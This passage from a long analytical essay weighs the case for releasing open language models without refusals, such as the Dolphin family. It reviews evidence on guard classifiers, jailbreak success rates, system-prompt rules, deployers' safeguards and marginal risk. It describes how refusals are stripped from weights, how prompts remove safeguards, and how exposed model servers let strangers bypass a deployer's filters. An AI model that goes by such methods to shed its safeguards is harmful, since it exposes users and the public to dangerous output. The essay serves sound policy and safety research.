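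Retrieved documents are a problem for guards too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guards that were given retrieved documents along with the text they had to judge, as they would be in many business chatbots. The documents shouldn't have affected the verdicts, but they changed them in 10.9 percent of checks on requests and 8.4 percent of checks on answers, mostly from right to wrong. The gpt-oss guards changed their verdicts on requests less often than Llama Guard did.

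A guard is probably still the best single layer for a deployer that has one or two simple rules and cannot train anything. But the guards that such a deployer could run itself cannot yet handle the long lists of interlocking rules that real organisations write.

### Adding rules to a model that has none

The older evidence on models without safety training is encouraging. Bianchi and colleagues found that training a LLaMA model on a few hundred safety examples made it much safer. They cautioned that this didn't solve every problem, and that the form of a request (an instruction, a question or an opinion) strongly affected how safe the answers were. A deployer that trains a model only on instructions such as "write an advert for beer" may find that the model follows the rule less reliably when asked which beer is best.

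Kim and Kim trained Llama 3.1 8B on standard refusals. The model turned down nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, but it complied with between 11 and 27 percent of requests in four harder sets, some of them disguised. Their tests also suggest that it helps to leave the stock apology out of the training answers and to name the forbidden act in the reason for refusing. When the reason named the act ("counterfeiting money is illegal"), the model answered 80 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 66 percent when the reason was vaguer. It still complied with only 4 or 5 percent of plain harmful requests.

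These experiments don't quite test premise 3, because the safety examples were part of the model's instruction training. In Hartford's argument, the deployer adds rules to a finished instruct model.

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to add refusals to four models from the Dolphin 3.0 family. They gave each model a safety prompt, ran it on about 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and measured how its internal activations differed between the two. They then made a small permanent change to the weights that pushes the model towards its state on the harmful requests, in which it tends to refuse. The method needs no training run. They removed the safety prompt before testing.

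Llama Guard 3 classified the models' replies to 550 harmful requests as safe or unsafe. With the added rules, the share of safe replies rose from 23.5 to 46 percent on the smallest Dolphin model, from 50 to 86 percent on the next, from 65.8 to 100 percent on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 64.4 to 92 percent on the largest. All four still answered more than 99 percent of ordinary requests, and their scores on general tests barely changed.

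The 8-billion-weight Dolphin allows a direct comparison with Meta's instruct model, since Hartford and Meta both started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The last three columns give the percentage of jailbreak attempts and other hard requests that succeeded, so lower is better. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.)

| Model | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | DAN prompts | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
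|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruct version | 98.2% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| Dolphin 3.0 | 65.8% | 90.3% | 54.7% | 94.0% |
| Dolphin 3.0 with safety added | 100% | 82.3% | 47.2% | 82.8% |

On plain requests, the altered Dolphin is at least as safe as Meta's model, but on jailbreaks its safety is still close to the original Dolphin's. Abu Shairah and colleagues say the method isn't meant to be the only defense against jailbreaks and recommend adding a guard. Premise 3 therefore looks true for users who ask directly and accept a refusal. It looks much weaker for a public website, because the layer restored the refusals but hardly any of the resistance to users who try to get around them.

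The comparison also shows that a deployer who relies on a guard alone loses the protection of the model's own refusals. On plain requests, Meta's model gives an unsafe reply 1.8 percent of the time and the unaltered Dolphin 34.2 percent. If the same guard screens both models, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, about 19 times as many unsafe replies will get past it with Dolphin, however accurate the guard is. In practice the guard and the model probably make some of the same mistakes, which would change the ratio.

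### Do rules in a prompt hold when the model obeys everyone?

Since Dolphin 3.0, the makers have advised putting the rules in the system prompt, so this layer matters most for their argument. Hartford and colleagues report a score of 76 percent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, which is respectable for a small model. But IFEval puts its instructions in the user's message. Mu and colleagues moved them into the system prompt and found that a model's ability to follow instructions in the user's message doesn't always carry over to the system prompt.

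Rules that shape an answer also differ from rules that forbid one. When Dolphin's coding assistant follows its system prompt over the user's request and answers in Go, the user still gets working code. A rule against discussing weapons requires the model to refuse, a behaviour that Dolphin's makers have tried to train out.

In the closest measurement, mentioned earlier, Meta's instruct model broke the rules in its prompt in about a third of its answers after researchers had fine-tuned the safety out of it. That model isn't a Dolphin, and a model trained from the start to follow its system prompt could do better.

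There is some reason to expect a Dolphin to respond to a safety prompt. The 3-billion-weight Dolphin's activations on harmful and harmless requests largely overlapped without the prompt and separated with it. So the prompt makes the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model may still not refuse them. When Abu Shairah and colleagues tried to add safety without the prompt, three of the four Dolphins became less safe.

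Apparently nobody has published how often a Dolphin model refuses when its system prompt tells it to. Abu Shairah and colleagues could have measured this, since they had written a safety prompt and had 550 harmful requests, but they removed the prompt before running the test.

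## Do deployers add the safeguards?

A safety layer protects people only if the deployer installs it, however well it works in tests. According to Premise 5, deployers who serve the public will add rules, and Hartford leaves this work to people he doesn't know.

The makers' advice probably doesn't apply to many of those people. The *dolphin-2.2-70b* page from dphn, the account that now holds the Dolphin models, repeats the earlier advice to add an alignment layer before "exposing the model as a service". Someone who runs Dolphin alone on a laptop isn't offering a service, so the advice doesn't apply to them, and they have little reason to restrict themselves. Much of the use of uncensored models is probably like this. 10a Labs reports that 43 percent of the public applications it found for such models mention Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, and Sokhansanj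 found almost no uncensored models for rent.

Premise 5 therefore doesn't cover home use, which proponents have to defend on the grounds of ownership and the user's own responsibility. The line between home use and deployment isn't always clear, since a parent may install a model that a child uses. But the premise mainly concerns public websites, bots on messaging apps and businesses that offer a model to customers.

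### What people build on uncensored models

The largest count of applications comes from a September 2026 study by 10a Labs. The company found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also searched GitHub and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that run on, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Dolphin models power 499 of them, or 30 percent. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, because Ollama's own library includes Dolphin and a programmer can add it with a single command.

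General chatbots make up 37 percent of the applications. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing software make up 16 percent each, and the rest include erotic role-play and coding tools. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, which it defines as designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because people could use them for good or bad purposes. It had no class for harmless software, so it would class a program that summarises a company's invoices as ambiguous.

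The 25 percent figure is uncertain because GPT-5 classified the applications in a single pass, and 10a Labs didn't check the results against human judgments or measure the error rate. If GPT-5 caught every malicious application but also mislabelled one in ten of the others, the true share would be about 17 percent. If it missed three in ten malicious applications and raised no false alarms, the true share would be about 36 percent. Mistakes in choosing which applications to list could also distort the figure, since wrongly keeping 1 percent of the irrelevant candidates would have added about 430 applications, roughly a quarter of the total.

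The study also covers only public code. A bank that runs a model inside its own systems doesn't publish the software, and neither do most companies that sell a chatbot. Many GitHub projects, meanwhile, have hardly any users. The 1,643 applications have a little over 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of about seven each.

10a Labs has a commercial interest in the subject. According to WFH.team's *10a Labs remote jobs and company guide*, a profile on a job site, the company sells threat intelligence, attack testing and model evaluation to customers that include leading AI labs. Simplify's *10a Labs*, a similar profile, mentions the company's own classifier for moderating content in real time. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the study is open about its limits, but its only two categories, "malicious" and "ambiguous", were chosen by a company that sells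 safeguards.

In an earlier study, from August 2025, Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models, and two security professionals spent seven days reading the code and descriptions of the results. They found 229 applications and judged that most were local services with benign purposes. They classed 14 of them (6 percent) as malicious, a quarter of the share that 10a Labs found.

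Part of the gap may come from the search terms. 10a Labs also searched for words describing applications, which could turn up more software that advertises a harmful purpose. Its data also extend eight months later, and GPT-5 may classify applications more strictly than people do. Different definitions probably don't explain the gap. All 14 applications that Lin and colleagues called malicious were for erotic role-play or storytelling, which suggests that their definition was broader in at least that respect.

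Their definition of an uncensored model is broader too. It covers any model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them. It therefore includes pretrained models such as Mistral-7B, which were never trained to refuse, and this helps explain their count of 11,598 uncensored models. Mistral-7B is the most downloaded of these, with almost 20 million downloads. None of the ten most downloaded has "uncensored" in its name. One of the ten is Zephyr, which Krishna and colleagues at Apple chose for their safety adapter because it lacked safety training. Researchers and companies use these models for many purposes, so the downloads don't measure how many people wanted a model without refusals.

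Lin and colleagues also looked at web services, which are much closer to the subject of premise 5. They collected 853 sites from directories of AI applications and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They identified the models that 65 of the sites were running from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Of those 65 sites, 52 used at least one open model that counted as uncensored, and they classed 43 of the 52 as offering malicious services.

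Of the 52, 37 offered erotic role-play, which Hartford defends as a legal use, and only 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, which Hartford's argument cannot justify.

More importantly for premise 5, Lin and colleagues looked for sites that advertised themselves as uncensored. Suppose 500 services run on uncensored models and 450 of them have added sensible rules. Those 450 have no reason to call themselves uncensored, so a search for the word finds only the other 50, just as it would if the 450 didn't exist. Such a search can show what the least restricted services do, but not how common they are.

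Another of their findings bears on whether deployers follow what a model's page asks of them. Of the 52 services, 25 were charging for models whose licences didn't allow that commercial use. A licence is a legal condition, while the makers of Dolphin only offered deployers advice.

### Layers that make a model more harmful

In the argument, the layer that a deployer adds is a safeguard. But a model that lets a charity add its own rules also lets other people add theirs, and some of the applications are examples of this.

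10a Labs describes one GitHub user who built two offensive hacking tools on Dolphin 2.6. The user didn't alter the model. The harmful purpose came from the prompts, the connected tools and the design of the application. 10a Labs says that the 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 dedicated malware generators in its data follow the same pattern. (Many of the 257 may be for defenders, whose trouble with refusals is one of the better arguments for uncensored models.)

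Lin and colleagues found a clearer example, a program on GitHub called HitlerGPT. Its developer took a small pretrained model from the Pythia family and trained a LoRA adapter on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. Lin and colleagues gave it 192 prompts about Hitler and racist hatred and scored its answers at about 4 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. It answered nearly all of the prompts, while two models with safety training refused more than 90 percent of them.

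This is technically composable alignment, much as Hartford described it in 2023. A separate adapter gave Hitler's values to a model with no trained-in rules. The reply that Hartford commissioned from GPT-4 had included this objection, that hate groups are interest groups too. Starting from a model with its own refusals wouldn't have prevented the project, because anyone can train those away, but the author would have had to do more work.

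To test premise 5, a count of deployers who add a layer would have to separate the layers that restrict the model from those that push it further towards harm.

### Models left open to the internet

*Silent Brothers* (January 2026) counted one particular kind of layer that removes limits. SentinelLABS, a security research group, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to look for computers running Ollama that strangers could reach. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries, more than a third of which appeared only once.

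At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, had a standard system prompt that explicitly removes safeguards. This is a lower bound because the researchers could count only prompts that a host revealed when queried and that used standard wording. They would have missed prompts that people wrote in their own words or kept in a separate program.

Most of the hosts probably ran ordinary models. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order, but these families may include uncensored models, because an uncensored model such as Dolphin would presumably count as Llama if it was built on Llama. SentinelLABS doesn't say how many hosts ran an uncensored model or how many had a system prompt that adds restrictions, although the same scan might have shown the latter.

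Private use and running a service are also hard to separate in the scan's results. A third or more of the hosts, depending on how the networks are grouped, were on telecom networks, which include home internet connections. Some of their owners may have changed the setting to reach their own model from a phone. Doing so also made the model available to anyone who found it, often without a password. Owners who didn't realise this would not have known that the advice to add a layer "before exposing the model" applied to them.

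Strangers can also bypass a deployer's safeguard if the computer running the model is open to the internet. For example, if a small company puts its chatbot's content filter in its website's code, a stranger can skip the website and query the model directly. A model's built-in refusals would still apply to those queries, but an uncensored model would have only whatever limits remain in its weights.

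### Services that add some rules

The best-documented business running on Dolphin is Venice.ai, a chatbot service that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees launched in 2024. Its first model was a version of Meta's Llama 3. According to 10a Labs, Venice later commissioned a model from Dolphin's creator that has a reported refusal rate of 2.2 percent. It now offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

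Hartford said in 2023 that service providers should add alignment. But Venice, a service provider, paid for a model with less alignment. According to Çıtak's *Welcome to Venice AI!* (2024), Voorhees told reporters at the launch that the company wasn't trying to solve "any individual user's morality". Its chief operating officer said it wasn't Venice's job "to parent the children of the world".

Venice had a safety setting from the start, called Safe Venice, which subscribers could turn off for $8 a month. It seems to have covered only images. *Expanding "Safe Venice" Mode to Include LLM Inputs/Outputs*, a suggestion on the company's feedback board, says the setting hides sexual images and asks Venice to filter text too. That fits OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*, which advertises Venice's uncensored model as having "no server-side storage or filtering".

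Venice may also have put a few rules for text in a hidden system prompt. An anonymous user complained on the same board, in a post titled *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*, that hidden instructions still forbid sexual content involving minors and tell the model to deny requests that involve violence. The user doesn't explain how they learned this. People often learn such things by asking the chatbot, which can make up an answer, so the complaint is weak evidence. If it's accurate, Venice took a model with hardly any refusals, wrote a short list of limits in the system prompt and left the rest to its users. That would be what Hartford recommends, though with fewer rules than he seemed to want for public chatbots.

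Dolphin's makers have encouraged permissive deployment. dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored* describes a later joint project to make "the most uncensored version" of one of Mistral's models, and says that this version became the default for all Venice users. The page repeats the argument for composable alignment to businesses, but Venice is the only customer it names. It doesn't advise deployers to add safeguards, and its sample system prompt tells the model to answer regardless of ethics, law or safety. The Dolphin team is also a deployer. The page links to a public web chat and a Telegram bot that the team runs, and mentions no rules for either.

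Muah.AI, a paid service for erotic role-play with more than 14,000 active users, also runs on Dolphin. Lin and colleagues learned from its users' Discord discussions that the service had renamed two Dolphin models as its own. Press reports had revealed that Muah.AI hosted character prompts describing child sexual abuse. The service bans such prompts and has begun to remove them, but some users have reworded theirs to get past the rules. Its moderators, who check uploaded characters, are a kind of safety layer, but the rules they enforce cover one subject and apply to what users upload. Lin and colleagues don't say whether anything checks the model's answers.

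A case from image generation suggests that companies add safeguards when the press exposes a problem. Civitai is a site where people share image-generating models, and OctoML supplied it with computing. After a press investigation found that Civitai's users were generating images that could be child pornography, OctoML added a filter against sexually explicit images. Civitai blocked nude pictures of some celebrities and began altering requests on mature themes to keep children out of them. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML then ended its relationship with Civitai anyway.

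### Who has a reason to add a layer

These cases suggest that whether a deployer adds rules depends largely on what it sells and who can put pressure on it.

A company with a reputation outside AI has strong reasons to add safeguards. If Disney's chatbot told a child how to make methamphetamine, the story would be widely reported. Such a company would add safeguards to any model, but it has little reason to choose an uncensored one, because it wants most of the refusals that an ordinary model already has. As Peng and colleagues noted, most companies add their rules to models that already have safety training. So companies in general may add safeguards even if most of those that choose Dolphin don't.

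The main problem with premise 5 is that the deployers who choose a model without refusals aren't a random sample. Some, like the crime-fiction site or the security team, want to replace the rules with their own, and Hartford's argument fits them well. Others want no rules, because the lack of refusals is what they sell. If Venice put back the refusals its customers pay to avoid, those customers could use ChatGPT instead.

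Even a service of this kind has reasons to ban a few things. Muah.AI and Civitai both acted on child sexual abuse material, which almost everyone condemns and which brings the worst publicity. A defender of composable alignment could fairly say that the companies decided for themselves which limits mattered, without adopting OpenAI's views on everything else. But their limits covered little beyond this material and worked imperfectly.

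Hobbyists who publish code on GitHub are in a different position, because whoever downloads the software runs the service. The programmer can leave the safeguards to the deployer, as Hartford did, and the deployer may not know they are missing. 10a Labs found 110 repositories with connections to Telegram, a messaging app where people without technical skills can easily chat with an uncensored model. 10a Labs doesn't report whether any of those bots had a filter.

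Outside pressure works only on deployers that depend on someone else. OctoML could impose a filter on Civitai because Civitai used its computers, and a hosting company or an app store can do the same to its customers. Nobody has that power over someone who runs the weights on their own graphics card. The law may still apply to them, depending on what duties it gives deployers.

### How defenders can read the same figures

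The three studies are often alarming in tone, but a defender of Hartford's argument can accept nearly all of their numbers and still think the alarm is unwarranted.

| Study | What it examined | Harmful or set to remove limits | How it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 1,643 GitHub applications | 411 (25%) | One pass by GPT-5 |
| Lin and colleagues | 229 GitHub applications | 14 (6%) | Two human reviewers |
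| Lin and colleagues | 52 web services advertised as uncensored | 43 (83%), mostly erotic role-play | Researchers' own categories |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts | At least 201 (0.1%) | Standard wording in visible prompts |

On this reading, most people who build on uncensored models aren't criminals. Three-quarters of the applications in the least favourable GitHub study could be used lawfully, and document-processing software is as common as security tools. Many of the programs run on their owner's computer, where the advice to add safeguards doesn't apply. The high figure for web services comes from a search for services that advertise having no limits. All three studies would miss a company that had quietly added rules to Dolphin, because its code would be private, its website wouldn't say "uncensored" and its server wouldn't be open to strangers.

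Defenders can also point to deployers that added safeguards to models with few built in. The public demos of Alpaca and Vicuna had filters, and Open Assistant built a safety system. The system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected from public chatbots also show that deployers are willing to write rules.

Some of this is persuasive. The studies can't show that deployers neglect safeguards, and the 25 percent figure doesn't measure neglect. But the same gaps in the evidence leave premise 5 without support. It predicts what deployers do, so it would need examples of companies that chose an uncensored model and then restricted it. The chatbots whose prompts Mu and colleagues collected mostly didn't need those prompts for basic safety, because popular commercial models already have refusals. Alpaca, Vicuna and Open Assistant were research or volunteer projects with reputations to protect. Venice,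 the one commercial deployer that Dolphin's makers name on their recent page, advertises its lack of filtering.

### What a proper test would look like

None of the three studies measured how many deployers added a safeguard. Lin and colleagues recommend that deployers use guard classifiers such as Llama Guard, but they didn't check whether the 52 services had one. 10a Labs didn't record whether its 1,643 applications included a filter or a restrictive prompt.

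The easiest place to start would be 10a Labs' own list. Two people could read a random sample of 200 applications and note whether each one adds limits to the model, removes them or does neither, and whether it is meant for one person or for the public. This would estimate each share to within about 7 percentage points. It would at least replace the label "ambiguous" with evidence relevant to premise 5.

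Testing live services is harder, and it would need these steps.

1. Collect services from general directories of AI applications, without searching for words such as "uncensored", and identify the model behind each one. Lin and colleagues managed this for about a third of their 188 candidates, so many would remain unknown.
2. Send each service a fixed set of requests. Some should be ones that nearly any public chatbot ought to refuse, and the rest should be harmless.
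3. Send the same requests to a copy of the underlying model with nothing added, and compare the refusals.
4. Repeat the exercise with services that run ordinary instruct models.

The third step matters because an uncensored model still refuses some things. The 8-billion-weight Dolphin 3.0 gave safe replies to about two-thirds of plain harmful requests with no safety layer, so a service that refused that share might have added nothing. The harmless requests would show whether a layer refuses too much. Researchers would also want to weight the results by number of users, since Muah.AI, with 14,000 users, matters more than an abandoned Telegram bot. They would need permission or careful legal advice, and they couldn't test every subject, because asking a service for child sexual abuse material may itself be a crime.

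Neither method covers models that companies run internally. Researchers would have to ask the companies about those, preferably in a confidential survey that covers which open models they run, whether they chose any for the lack of refusals, and what safeguards they added before giving staff or customers access. Companies that added none may be less willing to answer, so the survey would probably overstate the use of safeguards.

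The earlier comparison of Dolphin 3.0 with Meta's instruct model gives an idea of how many deployers would have to add a layer. With nothing added, Dolphin gave an unsafe reply to 34.2 percent of plain harmful requests, and Meta's model did so for 1.8 percent. If some services using Dolphin added a perfect layer and the rest added nothing, those with the layer would have to handle about 95 percent of the traffic to bring the overall rate down to 1.8 percent. If the layer let through 1 percent of unsafe replies, they would have to handle almost 96 percent.

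Hartford would object to the comparison, with some reason, because he doesn't accept that every reply a safety classifier labels unsafe does harm. The numbers also come from one small model and 550 requests. But a defender who thinks most deployers are responsible probably imagines that something like 70 or 80 percent add safeguards. If 80 percent added a perfect safety layer, people sending these requests would still get an unsafe reply nearly four times as often as they would from Meta's model with nothing added.

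## If refusals are easy to remove, what does releasing a model without them change?

Defenders of uncensored models can answer the comparison with Meta's model by replying that Meta's refusals were never secure, because anyone with a copy of an open model can easily remove them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes open models as particularly susceptible to people getting round their safeguards, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A refusal in published weights therefore stops only people who make little effort to get around it. If that is right, publishing a model without refusals gives up very little protection, and important rules belong in the system the deployer controls.

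### What the model can't see

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason for looking outside the model in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether an answer does harm usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link can look just like a marketing email. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model isn't given, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails.

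They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. Someone spreading disinformation can have a model summarise real news stories accurately, then add the misleading framing themselves. None of these people needs a jailbreak or an uncensored model, so refusals protect even less than the defenders' reply suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Hartford that rules in the model will block innocent requests, and they compare such a model to "an overzealous censor". But they don't call alignment useless or recommend releasing models without refusals. They think models should refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material. They also gave sexual images made without the subject's consent as an example, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't know who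 consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to refuse all nudes, because wrongly refusing a nude does less harm than wrongly refusing an email. That approach weighs each kind of refusal separately, while Hartford's filter deleted refusals by their wording, whatever the request had been.

They also mean something different from Hartford by defences outside the model. Their main examples are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work where the attack arrives. Hartford's alignment layer is a system prompt or an adapter, and neither gives the model any more information about the page behind a link. The context argument supports a deployer's layer only when the deployer knows something the developer doesn't. The company behind the children's tutor knows that its users are ten years old, which is a good reason to let it write its own rules. But the operator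 of a general chatbot knows little more about a stranger's email than the model's developer did.

A service can watch accounts over time. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than building safety into a model, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than any single request. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring misuse. Venice's uncensored model, which OpenRouter advertises as having no server-side storage, would be hard to monitor this way.

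Within weeks of the essay, Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with many of the essay's points but arguing that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. A law teacher objected similarly in the comments on AI as Normal Technology, arguing that regulators care how manufacturers make planes and medicines even though people can misuse them.

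*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia, 2025), a later work by the same authors, also leaves room for refusals. It calls their brittleness inherent and probably unfixable, and still puts the main defences against misuse downstream. But it adds, "We are not against model alignment." It credits alignment with reducing harmful and biased output, and says it can create friction for casual threat actors. Publishing a model without refusals removes that friction.

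### Who a default protects

The effect of easily removed refusals depends on how many people give up when a model refuses. Suppose 1,000 people, each running a model at home, ask it for something dangerous. When it refuses, 900 drop the idea, 90 would switch to a model that answers if they could install one easily, and 10 would remove the refusals themselves. If only models with refusals exist, and the refusals work unless someone removes them, 10 people get an answer. If somebody also publishes an uncensored model that is easy to install, 100 do. If everybody starts with the uncensored model, all 1,000 do.

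The defenders' reply is true of the 10. Critics are worried about the other 990, who are protected because they never change the default or because finding an alternative takes effort. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

Critics also argue that several weak barriers can add up to a strong one, an approach engineers call defence in depth. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from November 2025, AI developers are adopting it by combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The update reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they get 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance, a single attempt would succeed about 7 percent of the time, so a safeguard that a persistent expert can get past would still stop most people who try once.

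But combining layers gives more protection only where the attacker can't remove them. A visitor to a public website faces the model's refusals, then perhaps a guard classifier, then perhaps a person who reviews the logs. Without the refusals, the other layers have more to catch, as in the earlier estimate for a guard with Dolphin behind it. Somebody who runs the model at home can switch off every layer, so the layering argument hardly applies there.

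The defenders' reply also creates a problem for their own case. If refusals are so easy to remove that they protect nobody, the novelist and the security team can remove them too, and a published uncensored model saves them only a little trouble. If removing refusals is hard for most people, a published model helps the novelist a great deal, but it helps the 90 people in the example just as much.

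Defenders of releasing models without refusals argue that refusals stop people who give up easily, whatever their intentions. A novelist with a deadline may give up after one refusal, while a criminal who expects to make money will keep going. This is a fair complaint about refusals in general, but a refusal helps some of the people who give up easily, such as someone who asks about suicide on a bad night.

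### Ready-made models

The figures on copying and installation from 10a Labs give some idea of whether ready-made models reach people who wouldn't make their own. The company found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an uncensored model of their own making, and 61 percent of them had published only one. Sokhansanj's separate survey counted about 43 million downloads. Downloads aren't people, but even if everyone had downloaded a hundred times, there would be about 400 downloaders for every known maker. (People who remove refusals for private use and publish nothing don't appear in either count.)

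Late in 2025 a new tool made refusals much easier to remove, which gives a rough test of whether the difficulty of removing them had been limiting use. Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. If the difficulty had been holding people back, applications should have taken off at about the same time, but their growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the tool existed. New GitHub applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

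10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, which was maturing at the time. 10a Labs' figures for individual makers fit this explanation. The account huihui-ai published 192 original uncensored models, which other people repackaged into about 1,800 copies. Yet only 109 of the applications use its models, compared with 499 for the Dolphin family, which is in Ollama's own library. The number of applications doesn't measure the number of users, though. The huihui-ai applications are more popular on average, with over a third of all the stars in the study.

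The evidence has a serious gap, because the study doesn't count applications built on ordinary models. Their number may have grown at the same rate, since people were building more AI software of every kind. The data also end in early March 2026, only about four months after the tool appeared, and applications that depend on it could take longer to write. The figures do support the more modest claim that programmers mostly use whichever uncensored model is easiest to install, which gives a maker who offers a finished, convenient model more influence than one who only proves that refusals can be removed.

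The effect of releasing a model without refusals may shrink. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing an open model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but became far more accessible in the months before May 2026. If removing refusals becomes as easy as installing a program, a model released without them will add little to what its users could do alone.

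Copying makes a release hard to undo. Other people repackage each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed form for home computers. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to about 1.9, while the Dolphin model that Venice commissioned has 73 copies. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs says that copies of its models persist elsewhere.

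A maker can't take back a popular model after releasing it. Defenders of releasing models without refusals can use the same fact. If a maker stopped publishing today, people would lose almost nothing, because they already have thousands of other uncensored models.

### Compared with what?

Researchers handle this kind of argument with the idea of marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* defines it as how far releasing an open model would raise or lower a given risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies, and describes a high-level consensus in favour of using it. As a subtraction:

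marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term is harder to estimate because it includes everything people would use instead. The answer also varies with the type of harm. A group that included Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but substantial for sexual images made without consent. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act as they improved.

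The first alternative to an uncensored model is an ordinary open model, and those already answer many harmful requests. For *The Safety Divide*, the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models with 10 prompts, repeating each prompt 10 times per model. The models gave harmful answers 68 percent of the time to a prompt about untraceable home-made guns and silencers, 44 percent of the time to one asking for the synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them, and 14 percent of the time to one asking for Holocaust denial.

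These percentages are rough. The ADL's software looked for words such as "weapon" and "suicide", which can also appear in a good answer. People reviewed some of the results, but the ADL accepts that it may have misclassified some responses. Most of the synagogue and gun-shop addresses were wrong. But the tests make it hard to claim that there would be no harm without the release.

Averaged over all the prompts, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 5 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the 17 models, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 did so 26 percent of the time. The ADL suspects GPT-5's rate is partly due to its often giving a partial answer where the older GPT-4o refused. The effect of removing refusals therefore depends on the starting model. Dolphin 3.0's official counterpart is the instruct version of Llama 3.1, one of the stricter models, so releasing Dolphin changes more than releasing an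 uncensored copy of a lax model would.

The organisation Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test, published in July 2026 as *Guardrails Under Test* in *CTC Sentinel*, a counterterrorism journal based at West Point. It put harmful requests about terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. Another 15 percent of answers began with a warning and then supplied the content. Models complied 42 percent of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher, compared with 17 percent when the user admitted wanting to cause harm.

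Somebody had removed the refusals from two of the 27 models, and those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Assuming every model gave the same number of answers, the other 25 fully refused about 61 percent of the time. The table shows these figures with the two comparisons described earlier.

| Test | Ordinary models | Models without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj: complied with unsafe requests | 19% | 80% |
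| *Guardrails Under Test*: did not fully refuse | about 39% | 89% and 100% |
| Abu Shairah and colleagues: unsafe replies to plain harmful requests | 1.8% (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) | 34.2% (Dolphin 3.0 8B) |

Each test used its own requests and definition of a bad answer, so the rows aren't comparable with each other. In all three, though, models with ordinary refusals declined a substantial share of the requests that the other models answered. The defenders are right that the baseline isn't zero, but a release without refusals still changes a lot for people who use a model without modifying it.

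Search engines are the second alternative, and defenders have long said that anything a model reveals is already online. Tech Against Terrorism tested this by running equivalent web searches, collecting what a competent person would find in a similar time, and grading the difference. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. Each model gave about 90 answers, and the 15 may include the two without refusals, so this shows that a model can add to a search but not how often. Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest in the result, because the article recommends benchmarks like the one it built.

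The last alternative is every other uncensored model. By the same subtraction, each of the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted adds almost no risk if the other 3,470 are already available. Every maker can say this truthfully, even though together they are the reason an uncensored model is so easy to find. The excuse was weaker in May 2023, when Hartford published his post and had far fewer models to point to. It is still fairly weak for Dolphin, because 30 percent of the known applications use that model family.

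### When the models get better

The effect of removing refusals also depends on how capable the model is, because its answers are dangerous only if they are useful enough to help someone do harm. Suppose an ordinary model answers 40 percent of dangerous requests and its uncensored version answers 95 percent. If 1 percent of a small model's answers give real help beyond what a search would, removing the refusals raises the number of helpful answers from 4 to 9.5 per thousand requests. If 20 percent of a stronger model's answers do, the number rises from 80 to 190.

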